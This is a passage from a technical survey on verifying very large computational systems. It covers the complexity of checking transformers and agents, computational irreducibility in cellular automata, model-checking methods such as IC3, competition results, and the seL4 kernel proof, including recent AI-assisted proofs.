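Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that the problem is NP-complete for *encoders*, transformers that read the whole input and give one answer. Their hardness proofs use hard attention that averages over tied positions. The table compares their results with those of Alsmann and Lange for state-space models whose updates depend on the current symbol.

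| Restriction | State-space model | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Bits per number grow with the logarithm of the input length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits, any input length | PSPACE-complete | Decidable, NEXP-hard |
| At most L tokens, L in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| At most L tokens, L in binary | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | NEXP-complete |

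Writing the window length L in unary is more natural for a real model, because reading a full window takes work at least proportional to L. The binary results apply to windows that double in length with each extra digit of L, while the model's description stays short.

### Agents with external memory

A context window of L tokens restricts a language model only if the model keeps nothing outside the window. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file store or a program interpreter. Cui, Wei and He (2026) show in *Position* that the computational power of models with a fixed window and fixed precision depends on what the surrounding software does when the text outgrows the window.

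| Treatment of long texts | Computational power |
|---|---|
| A summary replaces the earlier text | At most that of a finite automaton |
| The model reads the front of a queue, and each step removes one token from the front and adds one to the end | That of a Turing machine with memory proportional to the input |
| The model reads and writes unlimited external memory | That of any Turing machine |

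Coding assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have commands for summarising. A model that summarises what it has read keeps only one context window of information about it, however long the text. It cannot, for example, decide for every text whether the two halves are identical, because a long enough text contains more information than fits in the window.

With a queue, a window of only two tokens is enough to simulate any Turing machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input. On a given input the queue never gets longer, so the system has finitely many states and its behaviour is decidable. But it is undecidable whether there is any input that the system accepts. The system could check whether its input is a complete record of a particular Turing machine halting, which takes no more memory than the record itself. It would then accept some input exactly when that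 machine halts.

A system is *Turing complete* if it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that transformers are Turing complete when they write intermediate tokens, known as a *chain of thought*. The proofs require a chain of thought of unlimited length and numbers that use more bits as the text grows. If the chain of thought has polynomial length and the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, a form of hard-attention transformer solves exactly the problems in P.

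Softmax attention needs a further adjustment, because the same lead in score earns a token less weight in a longer text. A token whose score is 10 higher than every other token's gets about 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but only about 2% in a text of a million. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) therefore multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which keeps attention on a single token however long the text becomes.

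Cui and colleagues object that many of these proofs describe a family of ever larger models rather than one fixed model. All the proofs of this kind they reviewed let the window grow, and only two keep the number of bits per token constant. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even with a chain of thought. For example, it cannot evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. The codes that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero.

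Qiao and colleagues also prove that agents built from finite-precision transformers are Turing complete if their memory can grow. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to stop, another carries out one step of the Turing machine, and simple tools update the memory. The memory may grow in proportion to the number of simulated steps, so fixed storage supports only a limited class of computations.

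A test of the idea used 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. For expressions with 30 operations, three language models were between 18 and 35 percentage points more accurate when they worked one operation at a time with an external memory than when they answered all at once. On short expressions, working one operation at a time sometimes gave equal or lower accuracy, because a mistake in any step makes the final answer wrong.

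Real storage is finite, so the undecidability results do not apply to an agent with a fixed amount of storage. But the agent's state includes everything in that storage, and a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) has 2^(8 × 10^12) possible contents, a number with about 2.4 trillion digits. If the agent has m bits of storage, with m written in unary, and may run for as long as it likes, finding a violation is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because the agent is a short description of a system with polynomially many bits of memory. It is PSPACE-hard because even a model with a two-token window and a queue can simulate a Turing machine with m squares.

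Limiting the agent's running time, unlike limiting its storage, puts the problem of finding a violation back in NP. Suppose the agent must stop after T steps, with T in unary, and each step takes polynomial time. A certificate can then list the user's messages, the model's random choices and everything the agent receives from outside, such as web pages. A verifier can use this certificate to replay the run in polynomial time, however much storage the agent has. This holds only if T also counts the steps of the programs the agent runs, because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a system that can execute Python code is Turing complete whatever transformer it contains.

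## Computational irreducibility: the conjecture, its formal versions and the computer experiments

One way to find out what a deterministic system will do is to run it or a copy of it. Verification would be easier if there were always a faster way, but the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that there is none for most complicated systems.

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, starts from the fact that computers are physical systems. To predict a system faster than it runs, a computer would have to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. But Wolfram expects that no physical system can compute more than a general-purpose computer can, so if a system itself acts as a general-purpose computer, no computer could predict it faster than it runs. He calls such systems *computationally irreducible*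 and suggests that they are common in nature.

Wolfram claims in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting an irreducible system takes almost as many steps as the system itself. He derives this from a "Principle of Computational Equivalence", which states that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He concludes that practically every system is irreducible unless its behaviour is repetitive or nested. The principle is a hypothesis, so this conclusion is too.

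### Rule 90 and rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells that hold 0 or 1, and at every step all the cells update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. Under rule 30, it becomes 1 exactly when its left neighbour differs from "the cell or its right neighbour is 1". Starting from a single 1, the two rules produce these rows:

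| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding a cell without running the automaton. Wolfram Science, the book's website, explains that the rule's pattern is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers replaced by 1 and even numbers by 0. Row 5 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, so row 5 of the automaton is 10100000101, with an extra 0 between neighbouring entries. Entry k of row t is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t, so we don't need to calculate the numbers in the triangle. Finding a cell in row 1,000,000 takes a comparison of two 20-digit binary numbers, whereas running the automaton that far takes about 10^12 cell updates.

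Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about its centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. One is whether finding the nth entry takes at least on the order of n steps. Running the rule to reach that entry takes about n² cell updates. Wolfram expects that some method takes fewer than n² steps but strongly suspects that none takes fewer than n. He has tried neural networks and many statistical tests on the column and found no regularity.

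If the column eventually repeated, its nth entry could be found very quickly from the remainder of n after division by the period. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the column never settles on a single value, but does not rule out longer repeating patterns. A shortcut like the one for rule 90 might instead read the binary digits of n. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a finite automaton that finds the nth entry by reading these digits, lowest first, would need at least 8,191 states, which excludes only small automata. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that any method faster than n² would still be of interest.

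On a ring of n cells, rule 30 is a finite-state system, so it must start repeating within 2^n steps. Wolfram found that when it starts from a single 1, its period is about 2^(0.63n) for the sizes he examined. If that trend continues, a ring of 301 cells would have a period of about 10^57 steps, so knowing that it will repeat doesn't help to predict its behavior.

### Theorems about shortcuts

Some computations provably have no large shortcut. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that computers can solve more problems if they have slightly more time. For example, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) notes that machines can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps.

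The proof refines the diagonal argument that separates P from EXPTIME. The solver receives a program's code, padded to length n, and simulates the program on that padded code for n² steps. If the program outputs an answer within those steps, the solver outputs the opposite answer. Simulation slows a program down by a factor of about log n, so the solver finishes within n² log² n steps.

Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that nobody can speed up a *universal machine*, which runs any program it receives, by more than a factor of about log² n. This supports Wolfram's argument that nothing can outrun a general-purpose computer, but only for a method that must work for every program. Many individual programs, such as the binary counter, have shortcuts. Wolfram points out that a system's universality implies nothing about any particular starting state.

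Deciding whether a program halts within k steps is EXPTIME-complete if k is written in binary. The problem is in EXPTIME because one can run the program for k steps, and k is at most exponential in its number of digits. It is complete because any exponential-time computation can be converted into an instance of it. If the computation takes at most 2^m steps, k needs only m + 1 digits, and the program can be written to halt only when the answer is yes. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm.

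The time hierarchy theorem implies the stronger result that no method always answers in k^0.99 steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the program and its input. Such a method would solve every problem that takes 2^n · n² steps in fewer than 2^n steps for large n, which the theorem rules out. This result is close to what Wolfram claims, and it needs no unproved assumption.

However, these proofs need programs whose memory can keep growing as they run. For a system with m bits of memory, the problem is in PSPACE. Wolfram describes predicting a pattern's fate as PSPACE-complete for universal automata on a finite row of cells. If P = PSPACE, all these questions can be answered in polynomial time, even for runs of exponential length. So the claim that there is no general shortcut for systems with fixed memory is still a conjecture.

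Rule 110 is the best-studied universal automaton. Matthew Cook proved that it can simulate any Turing machine from a suitable starting row. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) recounts that researchers assumed the simulation took exponential time until Neary and Woods showed in 2006 that polynomial time is enough. Neary and Woods concluded that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, according to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009). The prediction problem is to find the middle cell's value after t steps, given a row of 2t + 1 cells.

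P-completeness is mainly evidence that parallel computers can't solve a problem much faster. Simulating t steps of a one-dimensional cellular automaton takes about t² steps on one processor, or t steps if every cell has its own processor. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* explains that a much faster parallel method would take only a power of log t steps with polynomially many processors. If any P-complete problem has such a method, then every problem in P does, which most theorists doubt.

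This does not show that one processor needs t² steps to predict rule 110. A method that took t^1.5 steps would be much faster and would not contradict the theorem. So *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes beyond what is known when it infers from the automaton's universality that one must simulate every step in sequence.

### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

The phrase "almost as many steps" is too vague for a theorem about a particular system. Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition of irreducibility that captures the idea that nobody can compute the nth state faster than by simulation, or without passing through something like the earlier states.

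They considered several simpler definitions. One required the shortest description of the nth state to be longer than that of the number n by some constant. But an automaton that adds a 1 at each end of a block also meets this condition. Another required each state to take a long time to compute from its shortest description, a property called *logical depth*. This definition excludes any system whose output is a single bit, because a short program can print 0 or 1.

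Their final definition applies to any function f on whole numbers, where f(n) might be the nth row of an automaton. An *enumerating machine* for f computes f(1), f(2) and so on, in order, up to f(n). The function is irreducible if every machine that computes it writes down a series of intermediate results, and some fixed program can quickly convert the ith result into f(i). "Quickly" means in much less time than the best enumerating machine takes for an average step.

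Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no machine computes an irreducible function f faster than the best enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. Adding the conversions to any machine for f turns it into an enumerating machine and takes too little extra time to matter, so the original machine cannot have been much faster than the best enumerating machine.

The time limit on conversions was too strict. The nth row of rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells, so writing it takes about as long as an average step of the simulation. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) therefore allows a conversion to take that long.

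Another difficulty is that the revised definition assumes f has a fastest program. Manuel Blum proved that for some specially constructed problems, every program has a much faster alternative. Zwirn restricts the definition to functions with a fastest program and expects these to include natural problems. Irreducibility may also depend on how one describes a system. Zwirn cites Reisinger and colleagues, who re-encoded a game with reducible rules as a process that appeared irreducible.

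The biggest gap is that nobody has proved any particular automaton irreducible in this sense. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed rule 30, rule 110 and several functions as candidates, including 2^n written in base 10. That function doesn't qualify, because it can be computed faster than by repeated doubling. To get 2^13, for example, one can square 2^3 to get 2^6, square that to get 2^12, and double the result.

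The digits of successive powers of 2 also form a cellular automaton with ten values per cell. Each new digit depends only on the old digit and on whether the digit to its right is at least 5, which produces a carry. Wolfram presents this automaton as an example of behaviour that looks complex but is reducible. Repeated squaring finds any digit of row n in about n log³ n operations, compared with n² for simulation. According to Wolfram Science, Wolfram strongly suspects that such cases are very rare. But the example shows that looking complex is weak evidence of irreducibility, particularly since experts had listed the same function as a candidate for irreducibility.

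### Coarse-graining experiments

Even if a system's exact state can only be found by simulating every step, a rougher description of it may take less computation to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such descriptions of all 256 elementary cellular automata.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and ran the automaton N steps at a time. They gave each of the 2^N possible blocks one of a smaller number of labels, which discards information. The assignment works if a block's label after N steps depends only on the current labels of that block and its two neighbours. The labels then form a cellular automaton, and running it gives the same result as running the original and labelling the blocks afterwards.

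Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 if it was 111 and 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier, and so from nine 1s in a row three steps earlier. A block is therefore 111 exactly when it and both its neighbours were 111 three steps before. The block labels thus follow rule 128, under which every stretch of 1s shrinks steadily from both ends, so one can predict when any long stretch of 1s will disappear without following the rest of the pattern.

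Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse version of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under symmetry. They did not know whether these failed for a deep reason or because the search lacked computing power. A coarse version can still be hard to predict. For rule 110 with blocks of 11 cells, they could eliminate only 463 of the 2,048 block values, and the resulting automaton is still complicated.

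Israeli and Goldenfeld reported only one easily predicted coarse version of rule 110, which labels each block by whether it is 01010. This combination can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so every label is 0 after one step. They call this trivial. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates the result when it reports that rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable at the right level of description.

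Israeli and Goldenfeld also treat rule 110's universality as proof that it is irreducible. *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses a definition like Zwirn and Delahaye's, says that a rigorous proof is still missing. By either standard, the experiments show that a system with complicated details can still have some predictable features, but not that these will include the features people care about.

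### Predicting one run and proving a property of all runs

A safety proof does not have to predict what a system will do. The absence of 01010 under rule 110 is a property of every run, and we can prove it by hand. Under this rule a cell becomes 0 only if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right neighbour are both 0. Suppose that some step produces 01010, and consider the cells just before that step:

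- If the middle cell of the five and both its neighbours were 1, the cell second from the left became 1 only if the leftmost cell's old value was 0. But the leftmost cell then had a 1 on its right, so it also became 1 instead of 0.
- If the middle cell and its right neighbour were both 0, that neighbour became 1 only if the rightmost cell's old value was 1. But the rightmost cell then had a 0 on its left, so it stayed 1 instead of becoming 0.

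Both cases are impossible. This short argument covers every starting row and any number of steps, including runs in which the automaton simulates a Turing machine that nobody understands.

Rule 30 on the 301-cell ring is another example. After 10^30 steps the row will still contain both 0s and 1s, although nobody can say what it will look like. A row becomes all 0s only if its cells were already all equal. It becomes all 1s only if it was the pattern 100 repeated around the ring, which is impossible because 301 is not a multiple of 3. So "the row contains both values" is an inductive invariant.

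Some automata have a conserved quantity, which immediately gives an invariant. In the HPP lattice gas, a simple model of a fluid, particles move along a square grid. Each site holds at most four particles, one for each direction. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their old paths. Otherwise, particles go straight. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that predicting this system is as hard as predicting rule 110. But no collision creates or destroys a particle, so the total number never changes. If a closed grid starts with 999 particles, 250 sites can never be full at once, because that would take 1,000 particles. To prove this, a verifier only has to check the 16 possible contents of a single site, even if the grid has 10,000 sites and therefore 2^40,000 states.

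Conversely, a system can be easy to predict but hard to verify. A ReLU network computes its output for one input in a single pass, but proving that no allowed input gives a forbidden output is coNP-complete. Wolfram describes a similar problem for cellular automata. Running t steps from one starting row is quick, but deciding whether some starting row leads to a given string of cells after t steps is NP-complete in general for universal automata.

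Irreducibility does matter when a safety property depends on the details of a long run. Suppose the bad state of the 301-cell ring is one particular row containing both 0s and 1s. The invariant about both values does not exclude this row. Unless someone finds a stronger invariant or a shortcut, the verifier may have to follow the run for roughly 10^57 steps.

Wolfram also applied his idea to AI in a 2023 essay on how ChatGPT works. He argued that the more fully a system uses its computational capabilities, the more irreducible its behaviour becomes and the harder it is to train. If he is right, people will often be unable to predict what a capable system will do without running it or doing a similar amount of computation. It might still be possible to prove that the system never does some particular thing, but this would require finding an invariant that the system's designers or its training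 had made true.

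## Experience with hardware and software: how very large finite systems are verified

Chip designers routinely verify systems with far more states than any computer could list. Their tools work with short descriptions of large sets of states or search for an inductive invariant.

### Binary decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* describes a set of states by testing one bit at a time, like a flow chart. Each result leads to another test or to a final answer, "in the set" or "not in the set". If two parts of the diagram are identical, the tool keeps only one copy and points both routes to it.

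For example, 2^63 of the 64-bit states contain an even number of 1s. A binary decision diagram for this set needs 127 tests, one for the first bit and two for each of the others, because it only has to distinguish whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

The tool can also apply a step of the system to a whole diagram at once. Suppose a system starts with 64 zeros and flips any two bits at each step, and the bad states are those with an odd number of 1s. The first diagram contains only the starting state. The tool computes a diagram of all the states one step away, merges it with the first, and repeats. After 32 rounds the diagram covers all 2^63 states with an even number of 1s. The next round adds nothing, so these are all the reachable states, and none is bad. The intermediate diagrams are larger than the last one because they record how many 1s there are, but none needs more than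 2,080 tests.

In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan and two colleagues presented this approach in *Symbolic Model Checking: 10^20 States and Beyond*, using a simple pipeline circuit as their example. The building with 20 lifts also has 10^20 states.

The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the bits. To check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a diagram that alternates between their bits needs 96 tests. If it tests all the bits of the first number before any of the second, it needs more than four billion, because it needs a separate branch for every possible first number. But Randal Bryant, who developed this form of diagram in the 1980s, proved that every order gives an exponentially large diagram for the middle bit of the product of two numbers.

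### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* uses a SAT solver to check whether a system can reach a bad state within k steps. The formula given to the solver has a separate copy of the state's variables for each point in time, with conditions that require each copy to follow from the one before.

The lock in the first section needs five bits, including those for the monitor that tracks the latest presses. For four presses, the formula has five copies of these bits and two more bits for each press, for a total of 33 variables. The formula for three presses has no solution, and the formula for four has exactly one, which gives the counterexample red, red, blue, blue.

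Most modern SAT solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL. The solver guesses the value of a variable, works out what follows, and adds a new condition if it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the conditions include "A implies B", "A and B imply C" and "B and C are not both true". If the solver guesses that A is true, then B and C must be true, which contradicts the last condition. The solver therefore adds the condition "A is false". This rules out half of all assignments, however many other variables the formula has.

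Bounded model checking is mainly a way of finding faults. A system with no counterexample of up to 100 steps may still have one of 101. Proving safety by this method alone requires a bound k large enough to cover the most distant reachable state, which for a 64-bit binary counter is 2^64 − 1 steps away.

### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

An *abstraction* leaves out some of a system's details. It allows every run that the real system allows, and usually some extra ones, so if the abstraction is safe, the real system is safe too. A counterexample in the abstraction may be one of the extra runs, so the tool has to check whether the real system allows it. If the real system doesn't, the counterexample is a false alarm, and *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses it to decide which details to put back.

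Suppose the lock also contains a 40-bit clock, which brings it to 2^43, or almost nine trillion, states. The property to verify is that the bolt is never open while the counter reads 0, 1 or 2. The tool starts by tracking only the bolt. This abstraction omits the counter, so it allows a run in which a single press opens the bolt with the counter at 0. The tool tries this run on the real lock, where it fails because the bolt opens only when the counter goes from 2 to 3. The tool therefore starts tracking the counter too. The new abstraction has eight states, and searching them proves the property without considering the clock.

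For software, the tool usually tracks facts about the program's variables. Microsoft's SLAM project used the method on Windows device drivers in the early 2000s, tracking, for example, whether a driver holds a certain lock on shared data.

### IC3

Aaron Bradley published *IC3*, also known as *property-directed reachability*, in 2011. It builds an inductive invariant one piece at a time. Each SAT query concerns a single step of the system, so the formulas stay small.

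A single-lane bridge has one traffic light at its east end and another at its west end. A controller stores the colour of each light and which side has the right of way. At each step it may change one of these three values. A light can turn green only if its side has the right of way, and a side can give up the right of way only while its light is red. Both lights start red, and a state is bad if both are green.

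The lights are never both green, but this property is not inductive. It allows the unreachable state "east green, west red, west has the right of way", from which the west light could turn green. IC3 deals with this as follows:

1. The SAT solver finds this state by looking for a single step into a bad state.
2. The tool confirms that no step leads into this state from the states it still considers possible. It then drops details for as long as this remains true. The colour of the west light turns out not to matter, which leaves a more general fact: if the east light is green, east has the right of way.
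3. The solver finds the mirror-image state, and the tool learns the same fact about west.

Every step preserves these two facts, and together they rule out two green lights because only one side can have the right of way. The tool has therefore found an inductive invariant. The proof would be the same if the controller also stored a million bits of traffic records that did not affect the lights.

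In more complicated systems, a fact may hold only for the first few steps, so IC3 keeps a list of facts for each number of steps and tries to carry each fact over to the next list. If two successive lists become equal, their facts form an inductive invariant. If IC3 traces a bad state back to a starting state, it has found a counterexample. For finite systems, IC3 is sound and complete, but it can take exponential time.

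### Competition results

Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report how the leading tools performed on a large collection of hardware and software models in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*. The organisers began with 20,532 problems and removed 5,412 that every participant could solve within ten seconds. They drew 640 safety problems from the rest and added 264 problems about whether something eventually happens. Each tool had an hour per problem on a machine with 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory.

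| Type of problem | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, described bit by bit | 330 | 274 |
| "Eventually" properties, described bit by bit | 264 | 220 |
| Safety, described with whole numbers of fixed width | 330 | 267 |
| Safety, described with such numbers and memory arrays | 310 | 165 |

The first and third rows contain the same 330 problems in different formats. The winner in the first row, rIC3, is based on IC3 and found 175 proofs and 99 counterexamples. In the first two rows, 86 of the 594 problems were not solved by any tool, and in the last two, 171 of the 640 were not.

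In the first row, a proof counted only if the tool also produced a certificate that a separate program could check. Preiner and colleagues report that nine of the 992 certificates were wrong. Running the tools on the bit-by-bit problems took 900 hours, while checking their certificates and counterexamples took 33. This fits the theory that checking an invariant is a much easier kind of problem than deciding reachability.

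SAT solvers have their own competition, with formulas from many fields. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best solver on a single processor core solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best parallel solver solved 337 within 1,000 seconds each.

SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that took part, gives the winning results for 2026.

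| Hardware | Time limit per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-core solver | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The organisers choose new formulas each year, so these numbers don't show that solvers got worse. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives only a planned range of 300 to 600 formulas for 2026. The 800-core system could use five times as much total processor time as the 32-core one. It gave answers sooner but solved only one more formula, as one would expect if the remaining formulas need exponentially more work.

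Neither competition measures how often verification succeeds in industry. Removing easy problems makes the tools look worse than they are in everyday use. On the other hand, a problem can enter the collection only if somebody has already expressed the system and its specification in a form the tools accept.

### Why running time often grows slowly

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, note that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware and software verification. To measure how the running time grows, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, took 766 designs from the hardware competition's collection. For each design, they used bounded model checking to produce a formula for every number of steps from 1 to 100, then timed a CDCL solver on each of the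 76,600 formulas.

| Growth of solving time with the number of steps | Designs |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Faster than linear, but polynomial | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| Unclear | 17 |

The solver ran without some of its usual optimisations, and a curve fitted to 100 steps may not hold beyond them. Even so, growth was not exponential for almost four-fifths of the designs.

Singh and colleagues suggest an explanation. If a solver works through an unsatisfiable formula in consecutive chunks, then after each chunk it needs only a summary of what it has established so far, expressed in the variables shared with later chunks. They call the sequence of summaries a *proofdoor*. For the bridge, each chunk could describe one step, and the summary would be the two facts about the right of way at that moment. The solver can derive each summary from the previous one and one step's chunk.

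If a formula with n variables is split into k chunks, it has a proof of size at most on the order of n · k · c · 3^(w+s). Here c is the largest number of conditions in any summary, w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is the largest number of earlier conditions needed to derive any new one. If w and s grow at most logarithmically with n, and k and c grow at most in proportion to n, the proof has polynomial size and an idealised CDCL solver can find it in polynomial time. A bad choice of chunks can make the summaries exponentially large, even if another choice keeps them small.

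The measurements fit this theory. On the designs with linear growth, Zhang and colleagues found that the solver usually built up small summaries step by step. On those with exponential growth, the summaries they sampled also grew exponentially. When they scrambled some of the easy formulas, which hides the order of the steps without changing the logical problem, the solver started with a worse order of variables, its summaries became larger, and it slowed down.

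This is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness of reachability, which concerns the worst case, and all the methods above perform badly on some systems. Engineered systems are rarely like the Turing machines in the hardness proof, because engineers divide a design into modules that communicate through narrow interfaces, and they know what each module is meant to do. The designer of the bridge controller introduced the right of way to prevent two green lights, so the invariant that IC3 finds is the designer's reason for thinking the bridge is safe.

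### The seL4 kernel

People can also write the proof themselves and have a program check each step. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues did this in *seL4* (2009) for an operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted access to the hardware. The kernel, also called seL4, has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. For example, the specification lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run. A more detailed version searches queues in order of priority, and the C code implements those queues as linked lists. The proof relates the states of each version to those of the more abstract version above it, and shows that every step of the lower version matches a step the higher one permits. This implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it eventually finishes,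 provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

The proof relies on more than 150 invariants. A simple one is that whenever one object in a linked list points forward to another, the second points back to the first. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger of the two main stages. The proof does not list the machine's states. A machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2^(8 × 10^9) of them, and doubling the memory squares that number without changing the reasoning about linked lists.

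Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need only about six person-years of proof. The complete proof has 200,000 lines. Use and testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification effort began, and verification found another 144.

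The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C are verified and that the rest are start-up code. According to seL4's website, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for some versions, but the proofs still assume that the assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches are correct. Newer proofs also cover security, showing for example that a program cannot change data without authorisation.

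seL4's page about its proofs reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code on which the verified versions depend, including start-up code and assumptions about the hardware. The contrast is good evidence that the proof works, and also that its assumptions matter.

A second well-known case is CompCert, a verified compiler for C. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof code, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

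The seL4 team designed the kernel so that they could verify it. It ran on a single processor core, allowed interrupts only at a few chosen points and left almost all device drivers outside the kernel. The programmers avoided several common features of C that would have complicated the proof. During the first stage, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half to correct errors and the rest to make verification easier. One feature added later affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that the whole kernel relied on. seL4's success therefore doesn't show that one could verify an ordinary kernel of the same size with the same effort.

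### Proofs written by AI systems

AI systems are greatly reducing the work these proofs require. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small, seven-billion-parameter language model on existing seL4 proofs. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of the training data. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different set of 340 seL4 theorems, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. The model also had a lot of help, since people had already chosen and stated each theorem and it received the relevant definitions and earlier results.

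Language models' success at writing proofs still varies by theorem. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem that experts proved in three steps. Language-model proofs of the same theorem kept failing, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof checker.

AI systems have also worked on much larger projects. Lean (2026), the organisation behind a widely used proof checker, describes the computer scientist Ilya Sergey's 39,000-line verification of the part of the programming language Move that checks how programs share access to data. Anthropic's Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. AI agents have also helped to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines that can run on several processor cores at once. The work took 102 days,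 including developing the verification framework, and revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the processor. Errors in that description can undermine an otherwise correct proof.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Tobias Philipp describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and a messaging program. An automatic prover established 49,280 separate conditions about the code. Philipp supervised the agent but wrote none of the code, and the supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. The proofs nevertheless missed several critical defects.

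A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining work and risk lies in the specification and the model of the hardware.

### Systems whose structure was learned

The seL4 proof shows that a system with an astronomical number of states can still be verified. The size of a neural network's state space alone therefore does not rule out useful proofs about it. But the proofs for chips and kernels depend on structure that engineers built into them, and nobody designs the individual weights of a trained network.

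Training might still produce short invariants, and a tool such as IC3 can search for them without a designer's help. We cannot tell from experience with engineered systems how often training does this. Scrambling the formulas slowed the solver down even though the logical problem was unchanged. Similarly, a network could have a simple internal organisation that existing tools fail to exploit because it is spread across many weights.

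Changes are also harder to manage in neural networks. When a proof about seL4 became awkward, the team could rewrite the function responsible and keep most of the other proofs. Retraining a network can change almost all its weights, and a proof that depends on their exact values may have to be redone. A proof that relies only on a feature of the architecture, such as a fixed limit on the output, would still hold after retraining.

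Writing the specification is another obstacle. The abstract specification of seL4 describes in 4,900 lines how the kernel responds to every request. For many tasks that people give to neural networks, such as recognising a dog, nobody can write an equivalent.

Engineers can, however, verify the software around a learned system. Klein and colleagues' proof allows the programs that run on seL4 to do anything with the data and operations available to them, so it covers faulty and malicious programs and would also cover a neural network. In versions of seL4 with the security proofs, a network without permission to change another program's data cannot do so, however it was trained. These proofs do not restrict how the network uses the permissions it does have. If it has permission to send messages to a motor, for example, the kernel will deliver harmful commands as well as safe ones.

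## Competition results on neural networks: how the verifiers work and what they solve

Neural networks have no designer's structure for verifiers to rely on, so the leading tools calculate a range that contains each unit's output for every allowed input. If the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds, the tools divide the problem into cases.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

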